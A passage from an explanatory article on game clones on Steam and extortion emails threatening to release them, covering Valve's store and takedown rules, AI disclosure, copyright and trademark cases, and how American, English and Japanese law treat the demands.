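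One of Valve's rules could hurt the original games. Valve says the images that represent a game across the store should contain only artwork and the game's name, because players find extra text frustrating. The red box that Nas added to mark the real haystack game looks like the kind of addition that reviewers discourage. If Valve enforced the rule strictly, developers would lose one of the easiest ways to show players which game came first.

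### How a takedown notice works

When the reviewers miss a clone, the original developer has to complain. Valve has one form for copyright claims, such as copied pictures or code, and another for trademark claims over names and logos. The copyright form follows a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and is meant for the copyright holder. Players can also report games, and Valve's staff look into those reports.

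In 2026, Microsoft used the copyright procedure against Allumeria, a building and exploration game that resembles Minecraft. In its notice, Microsoft accused the developer, Unomelon, of using Minecraft content and gave a screenshot as an example. Valve took the game down and told Unomelon about the complaint. According to Notebookcheck, Valve removes games immediately in such cases to avoid a lawsuit.

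The accused developer can then send a counter-notice stating that the game doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Valve restores the game unless the complainant starts legal proceedings within 10 days. 80 Level reported in *Steam Game Removed Following Microsoft DMCA Now Restored* that Allumeria had returned. According to Techdirt, an AI-driven bot run by Microsoft's copyright enforcement partner had flagged the screenshot, which wasn't from Minecraft.

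Valve doesn't have to decide who is right at any stage, so a notice works quickly. This helps a developer with a strong case, but a persistent copier can send a counter-notice and have the clone back on sale in 10 days. The developer then needs a lawyer, which a studio worried about a $200 demand may not be able to afford.

People with invalid claims can also use the procedure successfully. The horror game No Players Online disappeared from Steam a week after release because, according to its developers, a former friend falsely claimed to be a co-author. Techdirt reported that Valve restored it after a counter-notice. An extortionist could threaten to send a false notice instead of releasing a clone. Sending a notice would require no programming and no $100 fee, and for many small games, 10 days off sale at launch would be worse than a clone. No account of the three emails mentions such a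 threat.

A notice can work before a clone comes out, because the clone's store page usually has to be public for at least two weeks first. In Allumeria's case the complaint was about a single screenshot, and every store page has several. The table shows how early each measure could stop a clone on Steam.

| Measure | Who starts it | Earliest point | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Valve | Before the page is public | Copying that the reviewer doesn't recognize |
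| Copyright notice about pictures or text | Original developer | When the page appears | A clone with new art and wording |
| Trademark complaint | Owner of the name | When the page appears | A clone with a different name |
| Copyright notice about code | Original developer | When a demo or the game is available to download | A clone programmed from scratch |

A clone with its own name, art and code would get past all four.

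### What developers must disclose about AI

In January 2024 Valve began allowing more games made with AI on Steam, provided developers disclosed their use of it. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) reported that much of the disclosure would appear on the store page. Valve rewrote the disclosure form in January 2026. Developers must now state on it whether they used generative AI to create content for the game, including its store page, according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. Those who did must describe that use for players.

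The rewritten form is about what players see and hear, such as artwork, sound and story. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* says that developers don't have to disclose AI tools such as code helpers. But in March, two months after the change, Valve's own guide to the survey still listed code among the AI-made content to disclose, so it is unclear what someone who vibe-coded a whole game must say. A copier who had a coding agent write the program and bought the artwork could argue that they had nothing to disclose.

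Publishers must disclose an AI-made logo because the disclosure question covers the store page. Some of the haystack clones had no disclosure, though their logos looked as if they had been made with ChatGPT. If the logos were AI-made, the publishers broke a clear rule, and that would be easier to prove than copying.

In a survey covered in PC Gamer's *Major industry survey*, 88.4% of the games workers surveyed wanted Valve to make developers declare any use of generative AI. That would help players who avoid games made with it, but do little for a developer whose game has been cloned. The form has no question about whether a game imitates another, and a copier who declares AI use can still sell the clone.

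### Other stores

Console stores can remove a publisher more easily than they can keep it from returning. After the stolen version of The Backrooms 1998 disappeared, its publisher, Cool Devs, seemed to have been banned. Cool Devs had also originally published The Bad Parents, a close copy of Bad Parenting, which 404 Media later found on Nintendo's store under the name TrueMotion Interactive. TrueMotion was also selling near-exact copies of three better-known games, including Peak. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft didn't answer questions about the removals, so it is unclear whether they knew of any connection between the two publishers.

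Nintendo has also made cheap clones harder to find by ranking best sellers by revenue instead of downloads. To outrank a $20 game that sold 1,000 copies, a $2 knockoff now has to sell more than 10,000 copies, up from just over 1,000 before. Nintendo doesn't have to judge which games are copies. But the change also pushes down cheap original games, and it doesn't affect clones that players find by searching for the real game's name.

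Unlike Valve, Roblox doesn't require its creators to disclose AI use, and Klepek doubts that its young audience would care. In the autumn, Itch.io deleted what a GamesRadar+ headline called "a couple terabytes of AI slop". Deleting games in bulk doesn't separate clones from poor original games.

### Who gains from an open store

Giardino argues that Valve should make Steam better at matching players with games rather than limit which developers can use it. Vittorio Romeo's imitation of Super Hexagon supports this argument. It has been on Steam since 2021, costs $4.99, and still has a small community making levels for it. A reviewer told to reject clones might well have rejected it, and would also have had to rule on every card game and farming game that resembled an earlier one. Valve's mistake over the dinosaur card game suggests that such rulings would often be wrong.

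Critics complain that open stores earn money from clones too. 404 Media points out that these stores take a cut of everything they sell and so want plenty to sell. Klepek likewise says Steam has gone "all-in on inventory over curation". But a single clone earns a store little. At the usual 30% cut, Valve gets $300 from a clone with $1,000 in sales and spends some of that on reviewing it and dealing with complaints, so it seems unlikely that Valve tolerates clones for the money.

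Valve loses little when a clone takes a sale from the original. It earns the same $3 whether a player buys the $10 original or a $10 copy, but the original developer loses $7 when the player buys the copy. Unless the buyer asks for a refund or stops trusting the store, Valve has no financial reason to care which game sold. This is a reason to doubt that Valve will spend much on protecting originals unless players or developers push for it, though it doesn't make an open store a bad idea.

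### What Valve could do about the extortion

Giardino was right that police should deal with extortion, but they would need Valve's help because Valve runs the accounts involved. Anyone who demands Steam items has to name an account to receive them. A developer can report that account to Valve without paying, and Valve can check what else the account has received and where those items went. Gifts from several developers who don't know each other would be strong evidence of a scheme.

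Valve could also freeze the items. Its *Steam Subscriber Agreement* treats them as content that users license, and Valve can already ban an account from trading. Valve objects to restoring lost items because duplicates devalue the rest, but it could return items still in the extortionist's account without duplicating them. It would need to act fast and guard against people who regret a trade and falsely claim they were threatened. If the extortionist used a stolen account, Valve would have to trace the items to whoever finally sold them.

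The easiest measure is to warn developers. Valve explained a checklist on its developer news page on 3 November, and it could use the same page to describe the emails, tell studios not to pay, and say where to send reports. Publicity seems to have ended the Armada Collective's empty threats in 2016. By early December, journalists had reported no such warning from Valve.

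## What the law offers: the copy and the demand

Much of what developers call cloning is legal. But emailing a developer to demand $200 for not releasing a clone is very probably a crime in England and Japan, and probably one in the United States, even if the clone would have been legal or never existed.

### What copyright covers

According to Deviant Legal's guide, copyright usually protects original elements of a game, such as code, concept art, 3D models, interface designs, characters, animations, maps, music, sound effects and voice recordings. Ideas, concepts and styles are free for anyone to use. In the guide's example, Nintendo can protect Super Mario, but any developer may make a game about an Italian plumber who doesn't look too much like him. Anyone may likewise make a roguelite that works like Iron Pilgrim, but may not use Weasel Pit's drawings or code.

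Copyright protects code and art as soon as somebody creates them, even if the game is unfinished, and in most countries the developer doesn't have to register anything. The emails threatened to get a copy onto Steam before the original, but that would give the copier no copyright in the original's art or code. US law generally requires American studios to register a work before they can sue over it, and they usually can't claim fixed damages or legal fees for copying that began before registration.

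To win, the developer has to prove that the parts at issue are protected and that the other game copied them. The developer must also own those parts. A freelance artist who never signed a contract transferring the rights may still own the characters, and Deviant Legal advises studios to get such contracts in writing.

Copiers seldom confess, so courts usually infer copying from similarity and from the copier's chance to see the original. The person who copied Kamaboko's typing game did confess, which would settle whether copying occurred but not whether copyright protects what was copied. Copyright protects the wording of the manual that the copier used, but not the rules it explains.

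### Where courts drew the line

In *Tetris Holding, LLC et al v. Xio Interactive* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey considered an iPhone version of Tetris called Mino. Xio, a company founded by a recent college graduate, released the game in May 2009 and admitted copying Tetris deliberately. It had asked for a license, and after the owner refused, it studied copyright law and concluded that it could copy anything connected with the rules. It didn't take the original's source code or exact images.

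Judge Freda Wolfson agreed that anyone could use the rules of Tetris, which she summed up as fitting together falling pieces of different shapes to fill horizontal lines, which then disappear. But she held that Xio had also copied how Tetris expressed those rules, including the look and movement of the seven pieces, a board exactly 10 squares wide and 20 high, and the outline that shows where a piece will land. Xio's own expert had conceded that a designer could make the pieces in an almost unlimited number of ways. Wolfson pointed to Dr. Mario, which used the rules of Tetris with pills and viruses. She added that copying some of the smaller features might not have been infringement on its own, and that the wholesale copying of the look troubled her most.

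Two exceptions limit what a developer can claim. If an idea can be expressed in only one or two ways, anyone may copy the expression, a rule lawyers call merger. Anyone may also copy the stock features of a subject, known as *scènes à faire* ("scenes that must be done"). The owner of a karate game lost on this ground in 1988 and the maker of a golf game in 2005, because every karate game needs karate moves and every golf game needs sand traps. Wolfson thought Tetris was different because its falling shapes represent nothing in the real world.

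Nas's haystack game is closer to a golf game than to Tetris, because its hay has to resemble real hay, which makes its appearance harder to protect. Parts of Takashi Mochibe's Dragon's Chronicles would be hard to protect for a similar reason. The law firm FKKS counts wizards, elves and dwarves among the stock elements of fantasy that anyone can use. Mochibe's own characters, dialogue and story would be much easier to protect.

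Freya Holmér's rotating Tetris shows how awkward the distinction can be. Her new idea, the rotation, is a rule that anyone may copy. The pieces have the strongest protection, but they belong to somebody else. If her pieces and her copiers' pieces looked like the official ones, the owner of Tetris would have a better case against her and her copiers than she would have against any of them.

A second American case is closer to what the emails threatened. Spry Fox was developing Triple Town, in which players combine three matching objects to make a better one. According to Pocket Gamer's *6waves settles with Spry Fox in Yeti Town/Triple Town clone debate*, Spry Fox's chief executive said the publisher 6waves Lolapps had been negotiating to publish the Facebook version. He accused 6waves of using those talks to take ideas from the unfinished game and release its own, Yeti Town, on Apple's store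 first. Yeti Town replaced the bears with yetis, the meadow with a snowfield, and the sequence of grass, bush, tree and hut with one of sapling, tree, tent and cabin.

On 18 September 2012 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss the case, finding the sequence of objects and the setting similar enough for the claim to go ahead. Goldman, in *Recent Ruling in Triple Town/Yeti Town Game App Dispute Provides Cautionary Lessons*, found the decision hard to follow. The judge had first held that most of the shared features had little or no protection, since coins and the in-game shop were standard and the six-by-six grid was functional. That part of the ruling seemed to favor an easy win for 6waves.

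In *Spry Fox Attacks the Clones*, Lastowka (2012) suggested that if every object in a clone takes the place of one in the original, the overall pattern may count as copied expression even though no single object matches. Yetis, for example, do the same job in the clone as bears do in the original, and snowfields do the same job as meadows. Lastowka disliked clones but worried that if courts protected rules too strongly, large companies could own whole genres for a century and small developers would be afraid to make anything similar.

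The court ruled only that Spry Fox could win if it proved its allegations. Spry Fox never had to prove them because the companies settled for an undisclosed sum, according to Patent Arcade's *Case Closed*.

The owner of the card game Bang! took a similar argument further and lost. Bang! is set in the Wild West, where a sheriff and his deputies fight outlaws and a renegade, and some players keep their roles secret. The Chinese company Yoka published Legends of the Three Kingdoms, which moved the game to ancient China and turned the sheriff into a monarch, the deputies into ministers and the outlaws into rebels. A peach card replaced the beer card that saved a dying cowboy. Yoka's designer admitted that Bang! had inspired the game, and both sides agreed that the rules were nearly identical.

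In *DaVinci Editrice S.r.l. v. Ziko Games, LLC et al* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled for Yoka and its American distributor. In 2014 the same court had allowed a claim about the characters to proceed because a jury might have found them similar. In 2016 it concluded that what Yoka took from the characters, their special abilities and number of lives, was part of the rules. An experienced player offered evidence that abilities matter much more in the game than names and pictures. The court excluded his statement and wrote that it would not have changed the outcome. He may well have been right that players care more about the abilities, but copyright doesn't protect a game's rules.

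Yeti Town and Legends of the Three Kingdoms both changed the theme of the game they copied, but the courts ruled differently, so it is hard to say exactly how different a clone has to be. Yeti Town's change from a meadow to a snowfield may have been too small, while Legends of the Three Kingdoms' change from the Wild West to ancient China was enough. The rulings also came at different stages. The Yeti Town ruling only let the case past the first stage, which the Texas court had also done before it ruled for Legends of the Three Kingdoms. A copier who changes the setting, the art and the writing is fairly safe in an American court.

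Japanese courts have also ruled against original developers. Tokyo District Court (2013) compared two social-network games about collecting professional baseball players, first screen by screen and then as a whole. It found that they shared only ideas, rules and ordinary expression that lacked creativity. In February 2012, the company GREE won about $3 million from its rival DeNA in a claim over a fishing game, but it lost the award on appeal six months later.

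Developers can sometimes patent a specific game mechanic, as Nintendo did for Dr. Mario, but a patent takes years and costs far more than most small studios can afford. A developer who has already posted a clip may also be unable to get a patent in Europe, where an invention must generally be kept secret until the inventor applies.

Even a good copyright claim is slow to resolve. Wolfson ruled three years after Mino's release, and the Texas case ran from 2013 to 2016. Most small games make much of their money soon after release, long before a court would rule. Goldman advised developers in 2012 to compete with clones in the market rather than in court, which is still sensible advice for developers if nobody has taken their code or art.

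### Names, logos and unfair competition

Trademark law protects the signs that buyers use to recognize a product. Gamma Law's *2025 Video Game Development Primer* recommends registering a game's title, logo and tagline early. Registration wouldn't stop a clone with a different name, but it would help against the haystack copies whose titles differed from one another mainly in capitalization. However, a plain description such as "Needle in a Haystack Simulator" is harder to register than an invented name such as "Circusar".

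Trademark rights, unlike copyright, can depend heavily on who comes first. In the United States they depend largely on who uses a name first in trade, while Japan and the European Union mostly favor whoever files first. A copier who releases a game under the original's name, or registers that name, could therefore cause serious trouble for the original developer, although there are rules against registering in bad faith. American law lets a studio apply before release if it genuinely intends to use the name. If the registration succeeds, the studio's priority dates from the day it applied. Applying early is probably the most useful legal precaution for a developer worried about a clone coming out first.

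The look of a product, which American lawyers call trade dress, can also work like a trademark. Tetris Holding won on trade dress as well as copyright. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey required it to show that buyers associated the look with Tetris, that the look wasn't functional, and that buyers were likely to confuse the two products. Few people associate any particular look with an unreleased game, so a small studio would probably fail the first requirement.

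English law has a similar claim, called passing off, against a seller who misleads customers into thinking a product is someone else's. The original seller must have a reputation with customers, but may not need to have sold anything yet. In 1981 the BBC stopped a car company from using the name Carfax because the BBC had already publicized a planned traffic service under that name. A studio whose unreleased game is on thousands of wishlists could make a similar argument, at least about the game's title.

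Broader claims of unfair competition depend heavily on the country. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed the unfair competition claim over Bang! because federal copyright law overrode it. The Tokyo District Court also rejected the baseball company's claims under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The company had failed to show that its screens were a well-known sign of its business, and the court held that a sequence of screens was not the "configuration" of a product that the law protects from imitation. A 2023 amendment, in effect since April 2024, extended the law to imitations supplied over a network. The change may help developers when someone closely copies their characters or objects, but it doesn't give them ownership of a game's rules.

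At least one company has had more success in France. Voodoo, whose Hole.io had imitated Donut County, sued Rollic Games over a woodcarving game and won, 404 Media reported. Rollic's game had come out first, but Voodoo complained about an update that made it more like Voodoo's own. World IP Review's *Litigation in the ‘hyper-casual’ game market*, discussing a ruling on simple phone games, suggests that a court could treat even an improved version as a copy if it confused players and drew them away from the original. That might help a developer who can choose where to sue, but a small studio can rarely afford to sue in a foreign country.

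### What changes when AI makes the copy

A clone doesn't infringe copyright just because someone made it with AI, as Deviant Legal points out. But a copier who uses a model to reproduce protected characters can't avoid liability by saying that the model generated them.

AI makes it cheaper for a copier to stay within the law. Yoka had to pay for a whole deck of new artwork to move the setting of Bang! to ancient China. A copier in 2026 can use an image model to make new characters and a coding agent to write a new program, producing a game that shares only the original's rules. Decompiling a demo gives a more faithful copy, but a court would easily recognize it as infringing. The lawyer Michael Wang told 404 Media that cases of stolen files are fairly clear, but that people are often free to use even very similar ideas.

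Using AI can also leave evidence of copying. If a copier gave a model the developer's trailer and asked for the same game, the conversation would show that the copier had seen the original and what they had tried to take. The developer would normally need a court order to get the conversation, and would first have to know whom to sue. If the game was unreleased, the copier would also find it hard to blame the model's training, because a model is unlikely to have learned a game that nobody outside the studio had played. Close copying of the game's details would therefore suggest that somebody supplied them.

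Culp, Kind and colleagues warn in *5 Considerations for Video Game Companies in 2025* that a studio's own use of AI for core code or key art may also weaken or even forfeit its rights in that work. American copyright requires a human author, so purely machine-made pictures may have no protection. If someone copied one of the AI-assisted icons in Dragon's Chronicles, Mochibe might have to show how much of it was his own creative work, though Japanese courts would apply their own test. A studio can reduce this risk by keeping sketches and drafts and by having human artists create its main characters.

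The law on this is still unsettled. Law360's *AI 'Brainrot' Fight Tests Copyright, TM Reach Of Viral Memes* describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, an AI-created character in the form of a wooden drum with a bat. It is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in the character, or use it as a trademark after it has gone viral.

AI companies can prevent some copying without waiting for a court. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* reported that Anthropic's model had begun blocking requests to recreate games, to prevent infringement. Such a rule is bound to be less precise than copyright law. Recreating the rules of Tetris with new pieces is legal, and so was much of what programmers did when they rebuilt old games to learn their trade. Copiers can also switch to other models, including ones they run on their own computers.

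### The demand in American law

The federal law that most closely fits the emails is section 875(d) of Title 18 of the United States Code. It prohibits threatening to injure somebody's property or reputation in a message sent across state or national borders, if the sender intends to extort money or "other thing of value". The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The emails easily meet most of the law's requirements. The sender wanted Steam items, which people buy and sell for money. An email from abroad to an American developer crosses a border. Emails from abroad to Mochibe in Japan would be harder to prosecute in the United States, because prosecutors would need some link to the country, such as a server or an account there. The crime is complete when the sender transmits the threat, so it doesn't matter that nobody is known to have paid.

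The difficult question is whether releasing a clone would injure the developer's property. If the clone used the developer's art or code, it would, because copyright is property. If it used only the game's rules, the developer would lose sales to a legal competitor. A 1969 federal appeals court decision about garbage collectors gives prosecutors some help, because the court treated the right to seek customers as property under another extortion law. But a rival had threatened those collectors because he wanted them out of his territory, which is not much like releasing a similar game.

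A prosecutor would also have to show that the threat was wrongful. A federal appeals court read that requirement into section 875(d) in 1999, in the case of Autumn Jackson, who had threatened to tell a tabloid that the entertainer Bill Cosby was her father unless he paid her $40 million. The court wanted to protect people who make unpleasant threats to collect money they may be owed, so it held that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the person making it has no plausible claim to the money. The sender of the clone emails had no claim to $200 from Weasel Pit or Mochibe. A developer who tells a copier to pay damages or face a lawsuit does have a plausible claim and is generally safe.

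If the sender was bluffing, prosecutors would have a simpler charge in wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying. A sender who claimed to have a finished clone and promised a video of it, but had neither, would fit that definition well. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison.

State laws vary on the point that is difficult in federal law. California's extortion law covers threats of "unlawful injury" to property, which might not include a legal clone. Washington, where Valve is based, defines a threat broadly enough to cover acts meant to substantially harm someone's business or finances.

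### English and Japanese law

In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 calls the crime blackmail. A person commits it by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces", with a view to gain or intending to cause someone else a loss. The gain or loss must be in money or other property. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

The emails contained an explicit demand, and the sender stood to gain items worth $200. A defense lawyer would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that items in a Steam account are only a license from Valve and not property, since the Act covers intangible property and a developer would normally have to buy the items with real money. In 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that two boys had stolen a virtual mask and amulet when they forced another player to hand them over in the game RuneScape.

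Since the 1930s, English judges have read "menaces" to include threats of anything detrimental or unpleasant to the victim, not just violence. A threat to release a rival game just before the original clearly qualifies. The threat must be able to influence an ordinary person of normal courage, though it needn't have influenced the actual recipient. A British developer as unimpressed as Mochibe would still have received a blackmail demand if an ordinary developer might have given in.

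Finally, the demand must be unwarranted, which it is unless the sender believed both that there were reasonable grounds for it and that the threat was a proper way to back it up. The senders of these emails are unlikely to have believed either. A threat to release a clone can be blackmail even if the release itself would have been legal, so an English prosecutor could avoid the argument about ideas and expression. English courts can also try a blackmailer who wrote from abroad if the demand arrived in England.

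Article 249 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to frighten someone into handing over property or giving up some other economic benefit, with a sentence of up to 10 years in prison. Steam items aren't physical objects, so prosecutors would probably rely on the part about economic benefit. Mochibe paid nothing, so his case is an attempt, which Article 250 also punishes.

His jokes don't rule out a case either. An attempt depends on whether the threat was of a kind that could frighten someone into paying, and an email warning a small developer that it might lose the launch of a long-planned game could do that. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1954 that the threatened harm need not itself be illegal. The threat in that case was to report a crime to the police, and it is illegal to demand money for not reporting a crime even though anyone may report one. Lying about having a clone wouldn't excuse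 the sender, because Japanese courts treat lies meant to frighten the victim as part of the extortion.

Article 222, on intimidation, is narrower, covering only threats to a person's life, body, freedom, reputation or property. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. It doesn't require a demand for money, so it could apply even if the sender only wanted to scare Mochibe. But releasing a legal clone might not count as harming his property, and American prosecutors would face the same difficulty. Since the sender demanded payment, extortion is the more natural charge.

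### Why may nobody sell their silence?

A programmer may legally release a free game with the same rules as Iron Pilgrim, decide not to release it, or ask a stranger for $200. But offering not to release the game in exchange for $200 is likely to be a crime. The British legal scholar Glanville Williams described this puzzle in 1954, and philosophers and lawyers have argued about it ever since. Most of them discuss embarrassing secrets, but the puzzle also applies to the clone emails.

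One of the best-known answers comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In ordinary trade, he argued, the seller gives the buyer something that makes the buyer better off, while a blackmailer's victim gets only what they would have had if the blackmailer had left them alone. Nozick imagined a neighbor who plans an ugly building on his own land. Paying him to give it up is a fair trade if he really wants the building. But if he drew up the plans only so that you would pay him to abandon them, you are paying to remove a problem he created for that purpose, and Nozick thought the law could forbid that kind of exchange.

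The emails match the case of the second neighbor almost exactly. The sender seems to have had no interest in publishing a tactical RPG and would have had no reason to mention one if nobody could meet the demand. A developer who handed over the items would be no better off than if the sender had never written.

Nozick's answer explains very well what is wrong with a bluff, but less well why it should be a crime to threaten to publish a finished clone when the sender really wants to publish it. That sender gives something up by withholding the clone, and Nozick accepted that a seller of silence may charge for what it costs him. His example was an author who leaves a damaging fact out of a book and asks for the royalties it would have earned. A copier whose clone would have made $200 on Steam could therefore charge $200 to withhold it. But the developer would receive the same email with the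 same deadline from either sender, and could not tell whether the threat was a bluff. English law makes no exception for the sincere copier, and it is hard to see why it should.

The English test gets around this by treating the threat as a way of asking for money. Someone who is owed a debt may threaten to sue because a lawsuit is a proper way to recover it, but nobody owes a copier anything for not copying. The test doesn't solve the philosophical puzzle, since the result depends mostly on what counts as "proper", but a jury could apply it to these emails without much difficulty.

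### Evidence and reporting

A developer who receives an email like this should keep the original message in the mailbox, because a screenshot leaves out the routing records that investigators need to trace the sender. The developer should also save a copy of every reply, any Steam profile or trade link in the email, and any attachment, without opening the attachment. Publishing the text, as Mochibe did, does not harm a case if the developer still has the original.

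Separate evidence about the game itself, such as dated copies of the code, early drawings, test builds and private videos, shows what the studio had made and when. Most studios already have much of this in their version control software. If a clone appears, the developer should save its store page, trailer and any demo before complaining to the store, because the page may disappear once the complaint succeeds. NoGlyph could not have listed the identical functions without its own builds to compare with Little Field's files.

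Valve recommended reporting the threats to law enforcement. In the United States, developers can do this online through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the usual place for such reports. British developers can use the national fraud and cybercrime reporting service, and Japanese developers can contact the cybercrime desk of their prefecture's police. A developer who has already paid should report it at once, while the items may still be in the extortionist's account.

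None of the three developers is reported to have gone to the police, and no police force is known to have opened an investigation by early December. Output Lag and 稲川 mention no criminal complaint in their accounts of the emails. A developer might have filed one without saying so, and police don't usually announce an investigation so early.

A single report probably wouldn't get far. The FBI's center received more than 86,000 extortion complaints in 2024, many about far larger sums. To identify this sender, investigators might need records from an email company in one country, Valve in the United States and an internet provider somewhere else. Each request to a foreign government can take months. Few police forces would put that much work into a $200 demand the victim had refused, even where the law allows 14 years in prison.

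If the sender wrote to 1,000 studios, the demands came to $200,000 in total, and one investigation could deal with all of them. A shared Steam account, trade link or server address would be much better evidence of a single sender than matching wording. Investigators can find one only if developers report the emails instead of deleting them, and reports from people who didn't pay are just as useful for this. Developers' associations could help by collecting the original messages from their members and giving them to one police force.
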